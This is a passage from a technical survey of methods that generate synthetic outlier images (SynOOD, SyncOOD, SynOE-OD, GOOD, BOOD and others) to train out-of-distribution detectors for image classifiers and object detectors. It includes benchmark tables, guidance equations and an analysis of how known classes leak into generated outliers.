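| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
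| NegLabel | 75.47 | 74.74 | 94.30 | 25.73 |
| SynOOD | 77.55 | 71.68 | 96.21 | 17.11 |

SynOOD still accepts 72% of the near-OOD images. The best conventional method in the comparison, which does not use CLIP, has a near-OOD AUROC of 82.16%. Li and colleagues attribute this score to the method's training on all of ImageNet, while SynOOD uses only 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

### One-shot images and the number of samples

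Li and colleagues compared their repeated editing with a simpler approach, in which a text-to-image model draws a picture from each negative label in one pass:

| Training | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (NegLabel) | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| Image side only, one-shot images | 22.59 | 94.85 |
| Image side only, SynOOD images | 17.29 | 96.21 |
| Both sides, one-shot images | 21.93 | 95.01 |
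| Both sides, SynOOD images | 14.27 | 97.01 |

The one-shot images reduce FPR95 by less than a third as much as SynOOD's images do. This fits the results for SONA and RODEO, where outliers made from real photographs also beat those made from text alone. But the two sets of images differ in their starting point, their prompts and the use of gradients. Without a version that edits the photographs but skips the gradient updates, we can't tell how much the energy loss contributes.

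Performance improves as the number of synthetic images grows from 1,000 to 50,000, then declines slightly as it grows to 100,000. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the negative labels. With 75,000 images, training changes more than 7,000 of the 11,000 labels, which they say leaves too few unchanged to recognise easy outliers.

### SyncOOD: unfamiliar objects for object detectors

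Object detectors mark each object with a box, so their training outliers need a location as well as a picture. SyncOOD, which Liu, Wen and colleagues presented in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (2024), produces both:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 suggests objects with a similar use and size to a known one. For "person", the prompt gives the examples mannequin, sculpture, scarecrow, doll and puppet.
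2. **Repaint.** Stable Diffusion replaces a known object inside its box with one of the suggestions.
3. **Refine the box.** SAM, a model that finds the outlines of objects, locates the new object and gives it a tighter box.
4. **Filter.** SyncOOD discards objects whose new box overlaps too little with the old one, or whose features are too similar or too dissimilar to those of the original object.
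5. **Train.** A small three-layer network learns to separate the features of real and repainted objects. The detector itself stays unchanged, so it is as accurate on known objects as before.

The overlap measure in step 4 is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33.

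The similarity filter has an upper limit because objects that remain almost identical to the original are often failed edits. Objects with feature similarities above 0.9 were often blurred or unrecognisable, while the least similar objects were distorted or had turned into written text.

Liu and colleagues tested SyncOOD on two ID datasets, PASCAL VOC (20 everyday classes) and BDD100K (10 classes from driving scenes). The OOD images come from COCO and OpenImages. SAFE makes outliers by adding adversarial noise to training images, and DFDD generates them in feature space with a diffusion model. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

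| ID data → OOD data | VOS | SAFE | DFDD | SyncOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC → COCO | 47.53 / 88.70 | 47.40 / 80.30 | 41.34 / 90.79 | 36.44 / 86.52 |
| VOC → OpenImages | 51.33 / 85.23 | 20.06 / 92.28 | 44.52 / 88.65 | 13.34 / 95.37 |
| BDD100K → COCO | 44.27 / 86.87 | 32.56 / 88.96 | 30.71 / 90.74 | 22.67 / 95.44 |
| BDD100K → OpenImages | 35.54 / 88.52 | 16.04 / 94.64 | 22.67 / 92.48 | 12.96 / 96.26 |

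SyncOOD has the lowest FPR95 in all four tests, but its AUROC on the first is lower than VOS's and DFDD's. It needs few outliers, since cutting them from 14,000 to 2,000 raises FPR95 on the first test by only about a point.

*Dream-Box* also inpaints objects inside boxes, but training on its images of known objects with impossible features did not improve on an ordinary detector with the energy score. Liu and colleagues tried similar prompts in SyncOOD, using GPT-4's descriptions of abnormal objects such as a cat with two tails, and FPR95 on the VOC-to-COCO test rose only from 36.4% to 40.5%. The type of prompt therefore explains little of the gap between Dream-Box and SyncOOD. SyncOOD also filters its outliers and trains a separate network, and these differences may matter more.

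### Consistent context and accurate boxes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what makes the outliers useful. With VOC as the ID data, FPR95 changed as follows:

| Training outliers | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Full SyncOOD | 36.44 | 13.34 |
| Without the similarity filter | 39.29 | 13.68 |
| Without refined boxes | 39.55 | 13.72 |
| Edited scenes, with no object boxes | 48.01 | 18.61 |
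| New pictures of single objects | 51.99 | 20.70 |

Refining the boxes improves results by 3 points on COCO, and having boxes at all improves them by about 12. Images of single objects generated from scratch perform worst, although they look good. They differ from the training scenes in object size as well as context, so this comparison alone does not prove that context explains the poor results.

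Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of context more directly. They took two scenes that already contained a repainted object and changed part of the background, leaving the object alone. The similarity between the object's features and those of the original object fell from 0.62 to 0.36 in one scene and from 0.73 to 0.48 in the other. A detector's features for an object therefore depend partly on what surrounds it. If the background changed along with the object, the small network could learn to recognise the background.

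GPT-4's list of "novel" objects includes some that belong to known classes, which the filters may miss: beagle and labrador (dog), siamese (cat), sedan (car), holstein (cow) and merino (sheep). Names from other sources did slightly worse, with an FPR95 on COCO of 38.9% for WordNet and 39.2% for the language model Llama 2, which suggested a dog bed and a dog leash for "dog".

### Errors that the usual benchmark misses

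The COCO and OpenImages tests assume that the OOD images contain no known objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables in these images, both known classes in VOC. The tests count a correct detection of one of these people as an error.

FPR95 and AUROC also leave out objects that the detector misses, because they are calculated only from the boxes it draws. A standard detector trained on BDD100K drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages pictures. A good score on this benchmark therefore shows that a system can reject wrong boxes, but not that it can find unknown objects.

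Methods that don't train on outliers now do well on the same benchmark. At test time, RONIN inpaints each detected object as the class the detector predicted, then compares the result with the original. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) gets better results with less computation by using SAM 3, a newer model that finds objects by name, to look for the predicted class. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow and SAM 3 finds no cow there, the system flags the object as OOD. The paper's comparison includes VOS but not SyncOOD.

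### Street scenes: unknown objects learned as background

Detectors overlook unfamiliar objects partly because they are trained to treat anything without a label as background, and so learn not to draw boxes around it. SyncOOD cannot correct this because its small network only scores boxes that the detector has already drawn.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train the detector itself to find unknown objects. Their system, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

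1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin, a sofa or a vacuum cleaner.
2. Stable Diffusion paints them over known objects or onto empty stretches of road.
3. Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector that FodFoM also uses, checks each result. It tightens the box around a successful outlier and removes the box if it finds no object. If it finds the original class again, the system restores the original image.
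4. The detector trains on these scenes with one extra class for all unknown objects.

The main training set has 10,702 street images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers. The OoDIS benchmark then tests whether the detector can find real unknown objects and draw boxes around them. It uses average precision (AP), which rises when the detector finds more objects and falls when it raises more false alarms. The score is averaged over increasingly strict requirements for the accuracy of the boxes.

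| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

All three versions beat the earlier method on every test set, though the smallest does so only narrowly on RoadObstacle. RoadAnomaly is harder because its photographs come from the web and include unfamiliar viewpoints and groups such as flocks of sheep, while the training images contain at most three outliers each.

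A comparison with VOS shows the effect of learning to draw the boxes. Ilyas and colleagues trained each system on the same known objects and measured recall, the share of unknown objects found:

| Method | RoadObstacle recall | RoadObstacle AP | RoadAnomaly recall | RoadAnomaly AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector without outliers | 25.5 | 11.3 | 60.9 | 2.4 |
| VOS | 2.9 | 1.4 | 39.8 | 2.2 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 25.2 |

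On RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD finds 474 of 557 objects and VOS finds 16. On RoadAnomaly, the detector trained without outliers finds slightly more objects than SynOE-OD but raises more than five times as many false alarms.

The checks in step 3 are essential because, of the 9,952 cars that the system tried to replace, 1,307 (13%) were replaced with other cars. Restoring the originals raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Ilyas and colleagues point out that SyncOOD's filters would not catch this failure, since a new car can fill the old car's box and still look somewhat different.

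Accurate boxes matter far more here than in SyncOOD, because this detector learns to draw boxes from the examples, while SyncOOD uses the box only to select which features the small network receives. Using the original inpainting boxes instead of the refined ones lowers AP on RoadObstacle from 46.9% to 1.3%.

Another test supports the explanation about background. When Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 outliers in the images but removed their labels, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. Removing the same outliers from the images lowered it only to 25.8%.

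The extra class also works on real objects, including kinds absent from training, despite the concern that kept such a class out of *Dream-Box*. Twenty of the 90 object names also occur in the test sets, but removing those twenty lowers the ResNet-50 version's AP by at most 1.5 points.

Detection of known objects falls by 2 points, from 40.8% to 38.8%. Most of the loss is in rare classes that the outliers often replace, such as bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). Buses are also rare, but the system never paints over them, and they lose only 0.7 points. Using a quarter of the outliers keeps most of the benefit, with an AP of 46.4% on RoadObstacle, and reduces the loss on known objects to 0.4 points.

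## GOOD: steering the denoising steps with the classifier

GOOD (Guided OOD sampling) searches for outliers during denoising. At every step, the ID classifier scores the unfinished picture, and the gradient of that score pushes the picture away from the known classes. SONA also alters each denoising step but uses only the diffusion model's own noise predictions. GOOD doesn't need a text-conditioned latent space, masks or a list of other class names.

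### The case against perturbing embeddings

Gao and colleagues have two objections to Dream-OOD and the systems that followed it. One is that distances between embeddings do not match differences between pictures. A small change to an embedding can produce a picture that no longer shows the class at all, or one that looks just like the training data. Dream-OOD's example pictures drifted away from the class fairly gradually as the noise grew, though, so the effect of a change may be more predictable on average than for any single picture.

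The other objection is that replacing only the class name produces too little variety. It mostly changes the subject and leaves the style and setting to the rest of the prompt. Gao and colleagues also want outliers that differ from the training data in style or domain.

GOOD's outliers for the CIFAR-100 class "mouse" include realistic mice, cartoons and symbolic drawings. Whether this variety of style is desirable depends on what the detector should reject. If OOD means "a class absent from training", a cartoon of a mouse is still ID, and using it as an outlier teaches the detector to reject something it should accept. Variety of style is more clearly useful for detecting far-OOD images such as textures.

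### Scoring a picture before it is finished

Classifier guidance originally required a classifier trained on noisy images, since it has to judge pictures that are still partly noise. GOOD uses an ordinary classifier that has seen only clean ones. It relies on training-free guidance, a technique for which Ye, Lin and colleagues, in *TFG* (2024), combined five earlier methods into one algorithm. Each denoising step of GOOD has five parts:

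1. The diffusion model predicts the noise, using a prompt such as "A high-quality image of the hen".
2. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image, $x_{0|t}$.
3. The classifier computes an OOD score $G$ for this estimate, with a little random noise added to smooth the score.
4. The software computes the gradient of $G$ with respect to the noisy image $x_t$ and with respect to the clean estimate.
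5. The sampler takes its usual step and adds both gradients.

The result is

$$x_{t-1} = \text{Sample}(x_t, x_{0|t}, t) + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} G + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\mu_t\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}} G$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the two step sizes. With Stable Diffusion, the estimate is a latent, so it has to pass through the decoder before the classifier can score it. The extra computation makes each 512-pixel image take about 5.7 times as long as an unguided one.

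Gao and colleagues describe the prompt as setting a starting point near a known class, because pictures generated without a prompt can end up too far from the training data. In their algorithm, though, the prompt affects the noise prediction at every step. It keeps pulling the picture towards "hen" while the classifier's gradient pushes it away, and the step sizes determine the balance between the two.

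### The image-level gradient

For image-level guidance, $G$ is the energy, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x E(x) = -\frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}\,\nabla_x f_k(x)}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = -\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x f_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. Raising the energy therefore means lowering the logits, with most of the effort going to whichever class currently fits best.

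Suppose a picture has logits of 6 for "hen" and 3 for "duck", and all other classes are negligible. The probabilities are 95% and 5%. If brightening one pixel raises the hen logit by 0.2 per unit and lowers the duck logit by 0.1, the gradient is $-(0.953\times 0.2 - 0.047\times 0.1) = -0.186$, so GOOD darkens the pixel.

This differs from BOOD's guidance, which increases the classification loss for the original class. Suppose brightening a second pixel raises both logits by 0.2. The gap between hen and duck stays the same, so BOOD's loss has zero gradient with respect to that pixel. The energy gradient is −0.2, so GOOD darkens this pixel too. If the hen started turning into a duck, the duck's probability would rise, and the guidance would mainly lower the duck logit. GOOD therefore has no built-in tendency to cross from one known class into another. The older GAN method of Neal and colleagues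 also lacks this tendency.

Gao and colleagues interpret the energy as a measure of how probable an image is, using the density

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. High energy then means low density. But ordinary classifier training doesn't fit this density to the data, since the cross-entropy ignores the overall level of the logits. The link between energy and familiarity is a regularity that researchers have observed in trained classifiers, and it may be weaker for the unusual pictures that guidance produces.

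An appendix to the GOOD paper gives the image-level score as $e^{E(x)} = \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which has the wrong sign in the exponent. Following the gradient of that sum would make images look more like the known classes. The formulas in the main text are correct.

### The feature-level gradient

For feature-level guidance, $G$ is the k-NN distance, the measure Dream-OOD uses to choose its vectors. GOOD measures it in the classifier's own feature space. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of the picture and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the normalised training features, then

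$$D_k(x) = \left\|\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - z_{(k)}\right\|$$

and Gao and colleagues give the gradient as

$$\nabla_x D_k(x) = \frac{2}{\|h(x)\|}\left[\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - z_{(k)}\right]\cdot\nabla_x h(x)$$

The vector in brackets points from the neighbour to the picture's feature, and $\nabla_x h$ converts this direction into changes in the pixels. The printed formula is the gradient of the squared distance, with the length of $h$ treated as constant. The exact gradient of $D_k$ differs slightly in direction and does not grow as the picture moves away.

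Unlike Dream-OOD, GOOD measures the distance on an estimate of the picture, so it would detect a vector that decodes into an ordinary hen. The choice of $k$ matters little here, since sets of 3,500 outliers made with different values of $k$ had very similar energies.

At the highest strength, image-level guidance changes the whole scene, producing surreal colours and unnatural materials. Feature-level guidance keeps the picture realistic but adds unusual textures, postures or surroundings, such as a bird in an unfamiliar pose.

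### Two step sizes

The step size $\mu$ controls mean guidance, which changes the clean estimate directly. The step size $\rho$ controls variance guidance, where the gradient goes back through the diffusion model to the noisy image. For an ideally trained diffusion model, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_{x_t} G = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\Sigma_{0|t}\;\nabla_{x_{0|t}} G$$

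where $\Sigma_{0|t}$ is the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one. As Ye and colleagues explain, this makes guidance on correlated parts of the image reinforce itself, and opposing changes cancel.

Two neighbouring pixels in a hen's comb might each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between them. If the clean gradient is (1, 0), multiplying by the covariance matrix gives (1, 0.9), so both pixels change together. If the clean gradient is (1, −1), the result is only (0.1, −0.1). Variance guidance thus favours changes that could plausibly occur in a real picture over fine pixel patterns. In one test by Ye and colleagues, variance guidance alone reached about 66% accuracy, compared with 36% for mean guidance alone. Gao and colleagues likewise found that $\rho$ affects the energy of the outliers more than $\mu$ does.

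### Why GOOD pools 25 settings

The gradient determines which way to steer the denoising steps, but not how far. Weak guidance may produce outliers that are indistinguishable from ID images, while strong guidance produces outliers so easy to recognise that the classifier learns only a loose boundary. Gao and colleagues tried the values 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 for both $\rho$ and $\mu$ and kept the outliers from all 25 combinations, which range from images that closely resemble the ID images to ones that are clearly different.

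Weak guidance is also worth including because GOOD raises the OOD score of the same classifier that the outliers will later train, so stronger guidance produces outliers that the classifier can already reject more easily before that training. An adversarial method would instead look for outliers that the classifier still accepts.

The ablation on GOOD does not test whether pooling outliers from several settings helps, because no row shows the result for outliers from a single setting. One row is labelled "balanced sampling", but the rows for image-level and feature-level guidance alone also use pooled settings. It is still plausible that pooling helps, as SONA did better with a random mixture of difficulties than with any fixed one.

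### High scores without a visible change

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* why guiding with a classifier trained on clean images is risky. The classifier's gradients can be adversarial, meaning they change its output through small patterns that have little to do with what the picture shows. In one run that used a ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", the guidance loss fell to a low level even though the model failed to produce the bird.

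Another experiment started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. A classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the target classes, a cock and a goldfinch. The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

Noise helps because it smooths the loss. If a loss is never larger than $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ limits its slope to $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit is $1.6\,C$, and for $\sigma = 0.1$ it is $8\,C$. GOOD adds noise of at most 0.1 on one of its two datasets and 0.001 on the other, so its gradients can still be very steep and misleading. Gao and colleagues give 0.1 for CIFAR and 0.001 for ImageNet in one place, and the reverse in another.

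GOOD could produce an ordinary picture of a hen that gets a high energy because of a faint pattern. This can't explain all the outliers, because many have visibly distorted combs, feathers and claws. Still, Gao and colleagues use energy to show that their outliers are well separated from the ID data. Image-level guidance raises energy, so the energy would be higher even if the guidance had failed in this way. A separate classifier, or people looking at the pictures, would provide a better check.

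### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100

Gao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate 23,000 outliers:

| Guidance | Settings | Images per class and setting | Classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | 25 | 5 | 100 | 12,500 |
| Feature-level | 7 | 15 | 100 | 10,500 |

For feature-level guidance, the two step sizes are always equal, so there are only seven settings. The detector is a ResNet-34 that was already trained on the ID data and was fine-tuned with the shared loss from VOS, using a loss weight of 2.5. Training lasted 50 epochs on ImageNet-100 and 200 on CIFAR-100.

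The next table compares GOOD with the same kind of classifier trained without outliers, using either energy or k-NN distance as the score. The first three number columns give FPR95.

| ImageNet-100 test set | Plain classifier, energy | Plain classifier, k-NN distance | GOOD | GOOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.50 | 28.67 | 9.22 | 97.61 |
| Places | 50.80 | 65.83 | 24.79 | 94.82 |
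| SUN | 47.60 | 58.08 | 17.20 | 96.10 |
| Textures | 63.80 | 12.92 | 19.51 | 96.60 |
| **Average** | 48.68 | 41.38 | 17.68 | 96.30 |

GOOD's averages are much better than the 33.89% and 93.32% of NCIS, the best earlier system in the comparison. Accuracy on the known classes falls slightly, from 87.64% to 87.16%.

Textures is the exception to the pattern. The plain classifier with k-NN distance, trained without generated images, mistakes fewer texture images for in-distribution data than GOOD does. Gao and colleagues explain that textures are easy to separate in feature space but that Stable Diffusion has difficulty generating pictures with similar features. GOOD's low FPR95 on Textures may therefore come more from the distance in its test-time score than from the outliers it generates.

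On CIFAR-100, GOOD compares generators that make pictures of 512 by 512 and 128 by 128 pixels. A resizing step shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 for the classifier. This step is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through it.

| CIFAR-100 test set | FPR95, 512-pixel generator | FPR95, 128-pixel generator |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 19.37 | 6.65 |
| Places365 | 65.85 | 54.92 |
| LSUN | 18.82 | 6.09 |
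| iSUN | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Textures | 23.47 | 29.79 |
| **Average FPR95** | 25.66 | 19.50 |
| **Average AUROC** | 93.34 | 94.68 |

The smaller generator does better on every set except Textures, where fine detail may help, and uses about a tenth of the computation. Gao and colleagues attribute the better results to less resizing and a better fit to low-resolution images. Their CIFAR-100 comparison includes Dream-OOD and FodFoM but leaves out NCIS and BOOD, which both have an average FPR95 below 11%.

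No other group has reproduced these results. In *Beyond Empirical Support*, Sun and Liu (2026) copied GOOD's published figures into their comparison but left it out of their formal ranking because no official code was available. Their system, SBOG, perturbs embeddings, the approach that Gao and colleagues reject. It searches for vectors that have little support from the training data but stay close to the class name. Its average FPR95 is 15.33% on ImageNet-100 and 12.44% on CIFAR-100, lower than GOOD's on both. If the detectors used comparable test-time scores, this would be evidence against the claim that embeddings are the wrong place to search.

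### How much comes from the images and how much from the score

GOOD changes the test-time score as well as the training images. The ablation on ImageNet-100 separates the two:

| Outliers in training | Test-time score | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Energy | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
| Image-level only | Energy | 32.23 | 92.29 | 86.98 |
| Feature-level only | Energy | 32.93 | 91.98 | 87.24 |
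| Both | Energy | 30.82 | 92.81 | 87.16 |
| Both | Unified score | 17.70 | 96.28 | 87.16 |

Either kind of outlier alone gives most of the reduction in FPR95. Combining them lowers it by a further 1.4 points, some of which may come from having about twice as many images.

Training on the generated images lowers FPR95 by 17.9 points, and the new score lowers it by another 13.1, so the images account for 58% of the total reduction. They also account for 3.4 of the 6.8 points gained in AUROC. With the energy score, GOOD's FPR95 is only about 3 points lower than NCIS's, and its AUROC is slightly worse.

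A fair test of the images would also apply the unified score to the plain classifier, but the ImageNet-100 results do not include this combination. The CIFAR-100 comparison lists an FPR95 of 48.31% for a classifier trained without outliers, without identifying the score used.

The published figures for the separate scores allow a rough estimate. If the plain classifier used whichever of energy and k-NN distance worked better on each ImageNet-100 test set, its FPR95 would be 28.67% on iNaturalist, 50.80% on Places, 47.60% on SUN and 12.92% on Textures. The average would be 35.0%, which is 13.7 points below energy alone and better than Dream-OOD's 38.76%, without any generated images. GOOD's outliers would then account for the remaining 17.3 points of improvement, close to the 17.9 in the ablation.

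The estimate could be too high or too low. A blend of two scores can perform better than either score alone, in which case the images would have contributed less than estimated. It can also perform worse than the better score if the weights are poor.

### A score that needs the whole test set

The unified score is a weighted average of the k-NN distance $D$ and the energy $\hat E$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

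$$G(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat E(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\text{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

Here $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of k-NN distances in the test set and in held-out ID images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the weight responds. The score relies mainly on distance if the test images have unusual features, and mainly on energy otherwise. This suits the benchmark well because distance works better on Textures, and energy on Places and SUN.

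The weight $w$ depends on the other images in the test set. For example, when $a = 1$, an image with a distance of 0.7 and a rescaled energy of 0.4 scores 0.66 in a test set with a divergence of 2, where $w$ is 0.86. The same image scores 0.43 in a test set with a divergence of 0.1, where $w$ is 0.10. The threshold would have to change with the weight.

The benchmark presents each kind of OOD image as a separate dataset, so the weight can adapt to each one. A detector that processes images one at a time has no test set to compare with the ID data, and the next unfamiliar image could be a texture or a landscape.

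The appendix describes an even more demanding calculation, which measures the divergence between ID images and OOD images from one dataset at a time. Setting the weight this way requires knowing which images are OOD, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

A system that processes large unlabelled batches could compute the weight from the whole batch, but the result would depend on how common outliers are. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is OOD, then

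$$\text{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}}) \le \pi\,\text{KL}(q_{\text{OOD}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})$$

because the divergence is convex. With a divergence of 2 for the outliers alone and 1% outliers in the batch, the divergence of the whole batch is at most 0.02. At $a = 1$, the weight on distance falls from 86% to no more than 2%. The detector would then rely almost entirely on energy, for which GOOD's FPR95 is 30.82%. A larger $a$ would raise the weight, but the right value would depend on a share of outliers that the user doesn't know.

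Gao and colleagues report that adapting the weight makes detection more robust across the different test sets, although a fixed weight would work on single images.

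## Outliers that still show the known classes

Semantic leakage is the presence of a known class in an image labelled as an outlier. If hens are a known class, for example, an image of an ordinary hen labelled as an outlier is mislabelled, and training on it teaches the detector to reject hens. GOOD steers each image away from the known classes but does not check the finished image for them, and neither do most of the other systems.

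### What a leaked hen does to the loss

The shared loss from VOS has one term for ID images and one for outliers, and both depend on $\phi$, the number that the small network computes from an image's energy. Let $s = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ be the estimated probability that the image is ID. A real hen image pushes $\phi$ up with a gradient of size $1-s$, and a hen image labelled as an outlier pushes it down with a gradient of size $s$. If the detector gives hens a probability of 88%, these gradients are 0.12 and 0.88, so one mislabelled hen affects $\phi$ about seven times as strongly as one real hen. This ratio grows as the estimated probability for hens rises.

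The forces balance at a lower probability. Let $r$ be how common such pictures are among the outliers, divided by how common they are among the ID images. If the network can't tell leaked hens from real ones, the best it can do is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

In ImageNet-100, hens make up about 1% of the ID images. Dream-OOD generates 100,000 outliers, 1,000 from each class. If half of the hen outliers show ordinary hens, these leaked hens make up 0.5% of all outliers, so $r = 0.5$ and the estimated probability that a real hen is ID falls to 67%. If all of the hen outliers show ordinary hens, it falls to 50%.

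The formula also shows that the effect of leakage depends on how evenly it is spread across classes, as well as on the amount. Suppose 20% of the outliers are pictures of known classes, spread evenly over all the classes. Every ID image then gets a probability of being ID of 83% instead of nearly 100%, but true outliers still score near zero, so ID images still rank above them. Uneven leakage does more damage because it lowers the scores of only some classes.

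The usual measures would barely change if a detector rejected every hen. FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of ID images, which could be all the images in five out of 100 classes. If every hen scored below every OOD image, AUROC would fall by at most one point.

### Outliers too remote to be useful

An outlier can also be too far from the known classes to be useful, because the detector would reject it without any training. If the detector gives such an image a 1% chance of being ID, the loss gradient at the detector's logit is only 0.01, so training on the image hardly changes the network.

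Mirzaei and colleagues showed this with two older detectors, ALOE and ATD, which combine outlier exposure with adversarial training. Both normally use Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as their outliers. The researchers replaced it with house numbers, handwritten digits or plain noise and changed nothing else. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, detection got notably worse, particularly under attack.

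Efforts to remove the known object tend to push generated outliers too far from the training images. Yoon and colleagues designed SONA because they judged earlier generated outliers too distant, but staying closer to the training images increases the risk of leaving the known object in place. Doorenbos and colleagues found with NCIS on CIFAR-100 that detection is best at an intermediate distance from the classes.

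### When every outlier comes from a known class

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an ablation of BOOD. Liao and colleagues selected the training features nearest to a decision boundary, as BOOD normally does, but decoded them without pushing them across it. Each of these features represents a real training image, so the decoded images should show known classes. The other two rows of the table use features that were pushed across the boundary.

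| Features decoded | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary, not pushed | 99.61 | 7.83 | 76.51 |
| Chosen at random, pushed | 44.26 | 89.79 | 77.59 |
| Near a boundary, pushed (full BOOD) | 10.67 | 97.42 | 77.64 |

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%. The detector in the first row does far worse, with an AUROC of 7.83%. In about 92 of 100 random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it gives the unfamiliar image the more ID-like score.

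Reversing the sign of the detector's score would give an AUROC of 92.17%, higher than Dream-OOD's 90.15%. The detector must therefore have learned to separate the two groups well during training, but with the labels swapped.

Liao and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it could follow from the loss. Suppose the generated pictures have an energy of −12 because they show very typical objects, while real ID photographs have an energy of −10. The network $\phi$ receives only the energy, so it can separate the two groups only by returning higher values for higher energies. An unfamiliar image with an energy of −6 then gets the highest score. If this is what happened, the mistake arose because training included no true outliers to show where high-energy images belong.

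Accuracy on the known classes was only 1.1 points lower than with full BOOD, even though detection had failed completely. Most of these papers report this accuracy next to their detection results, but a normal value is weak evidence that the outliers are free of the known classes.

This run provides less evidence about leakage in the complete method. Pushing a feature across a boundary could produce an ordinary picture of the neighbouring class, which would also be a leak. If nearly all the pushed features did this, we would expect a similar collapse, so BOOD's AUROC of 97.42% makes such widespread leakage unlikely. But we can't tell from this result whether leakage is 5% or 40%, since a detector can rank images correctly as long as enough of its training outliers are actually outliers. Du and colleagues' test of interpolated embeddings also suggests that detectors can tolerate some leakage,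 since training on these embeddings improved detection on CIFAR-100 even though they easily produce pictures of known classes.

An experiment with a known mixture would be more conclusive. For example, one could replace 10%, 20% and 50% of BOOD's outliers with images generated from unpushed features and measure how often the detector rejects real images of each class.

### How the systems guard against leakage

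Some systems apply their guard to a vector before any picture exists, and others apply it during denoising or to the finished image:

| System | Guard | Check on the finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | Keeps the candidate vector farthest from the training vectors | No |
| NCIS | Rejects vectors that are too typical of the class | No |
| BOOD | Pushes the vector until the predicted class changes, then two steps more | No |
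| SONA | Steers the edit away from the known object's label | No |
| GOOD | Steers denoising with an OOD score from the classifier | No |
| RODEO | Discards pictures that CLIP matches with the original class name | Yes |
| SyncOOD | Discards objects whose features stay too close to the original's | Yes |
| SynOE-OD | Uses Grounding DINO to look for the original class | Yes |

A distance threshold on vectors works only if distant vectors decode into different objects. This is more plausible for NCIS because it finds its vectors with the same diffusion model that later generates the images. BOOD's safeguard has an additional weakness, since the class on the other side of the boundary is also a known one. SONA and GOOD improve on this by acting on the image itself, but neither checks whether the steering worked.

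Filtering with a second model is the most direct way to catch outliers that still show a known class. SynOE-OD does this without a similarity threshold, because Ilyas and colleagues give Grounding DINO both the new name and the old one, such as "penguin" and "car", and the model selects between them. They run it on only the area around the edit, because it often misses the new object in a full street scene.

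RODEO and SynOE-OD compare each generated picture only with the class it was meant to replace. That is enough for RODEO's main tests, which have a single known class. With 100 known classes, a picture meant to replace a leopard would pass even if it showed a tiger, which is also a known class. Comparing each picture with all 100 class names would catch such pictures and take little extra compute, because CLIP needs to encode each picture only once.

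### SBOG: staying close to the class name

SBOG requires rare vectors to remain similar to the name of the class they came from, which looks like the opposite of a guard against leakage. Sun and Liu use this filter because, they argue, a rare vector may lie at an informative edge, but it may also have drifted towards another class or become hard for the generator to decode.

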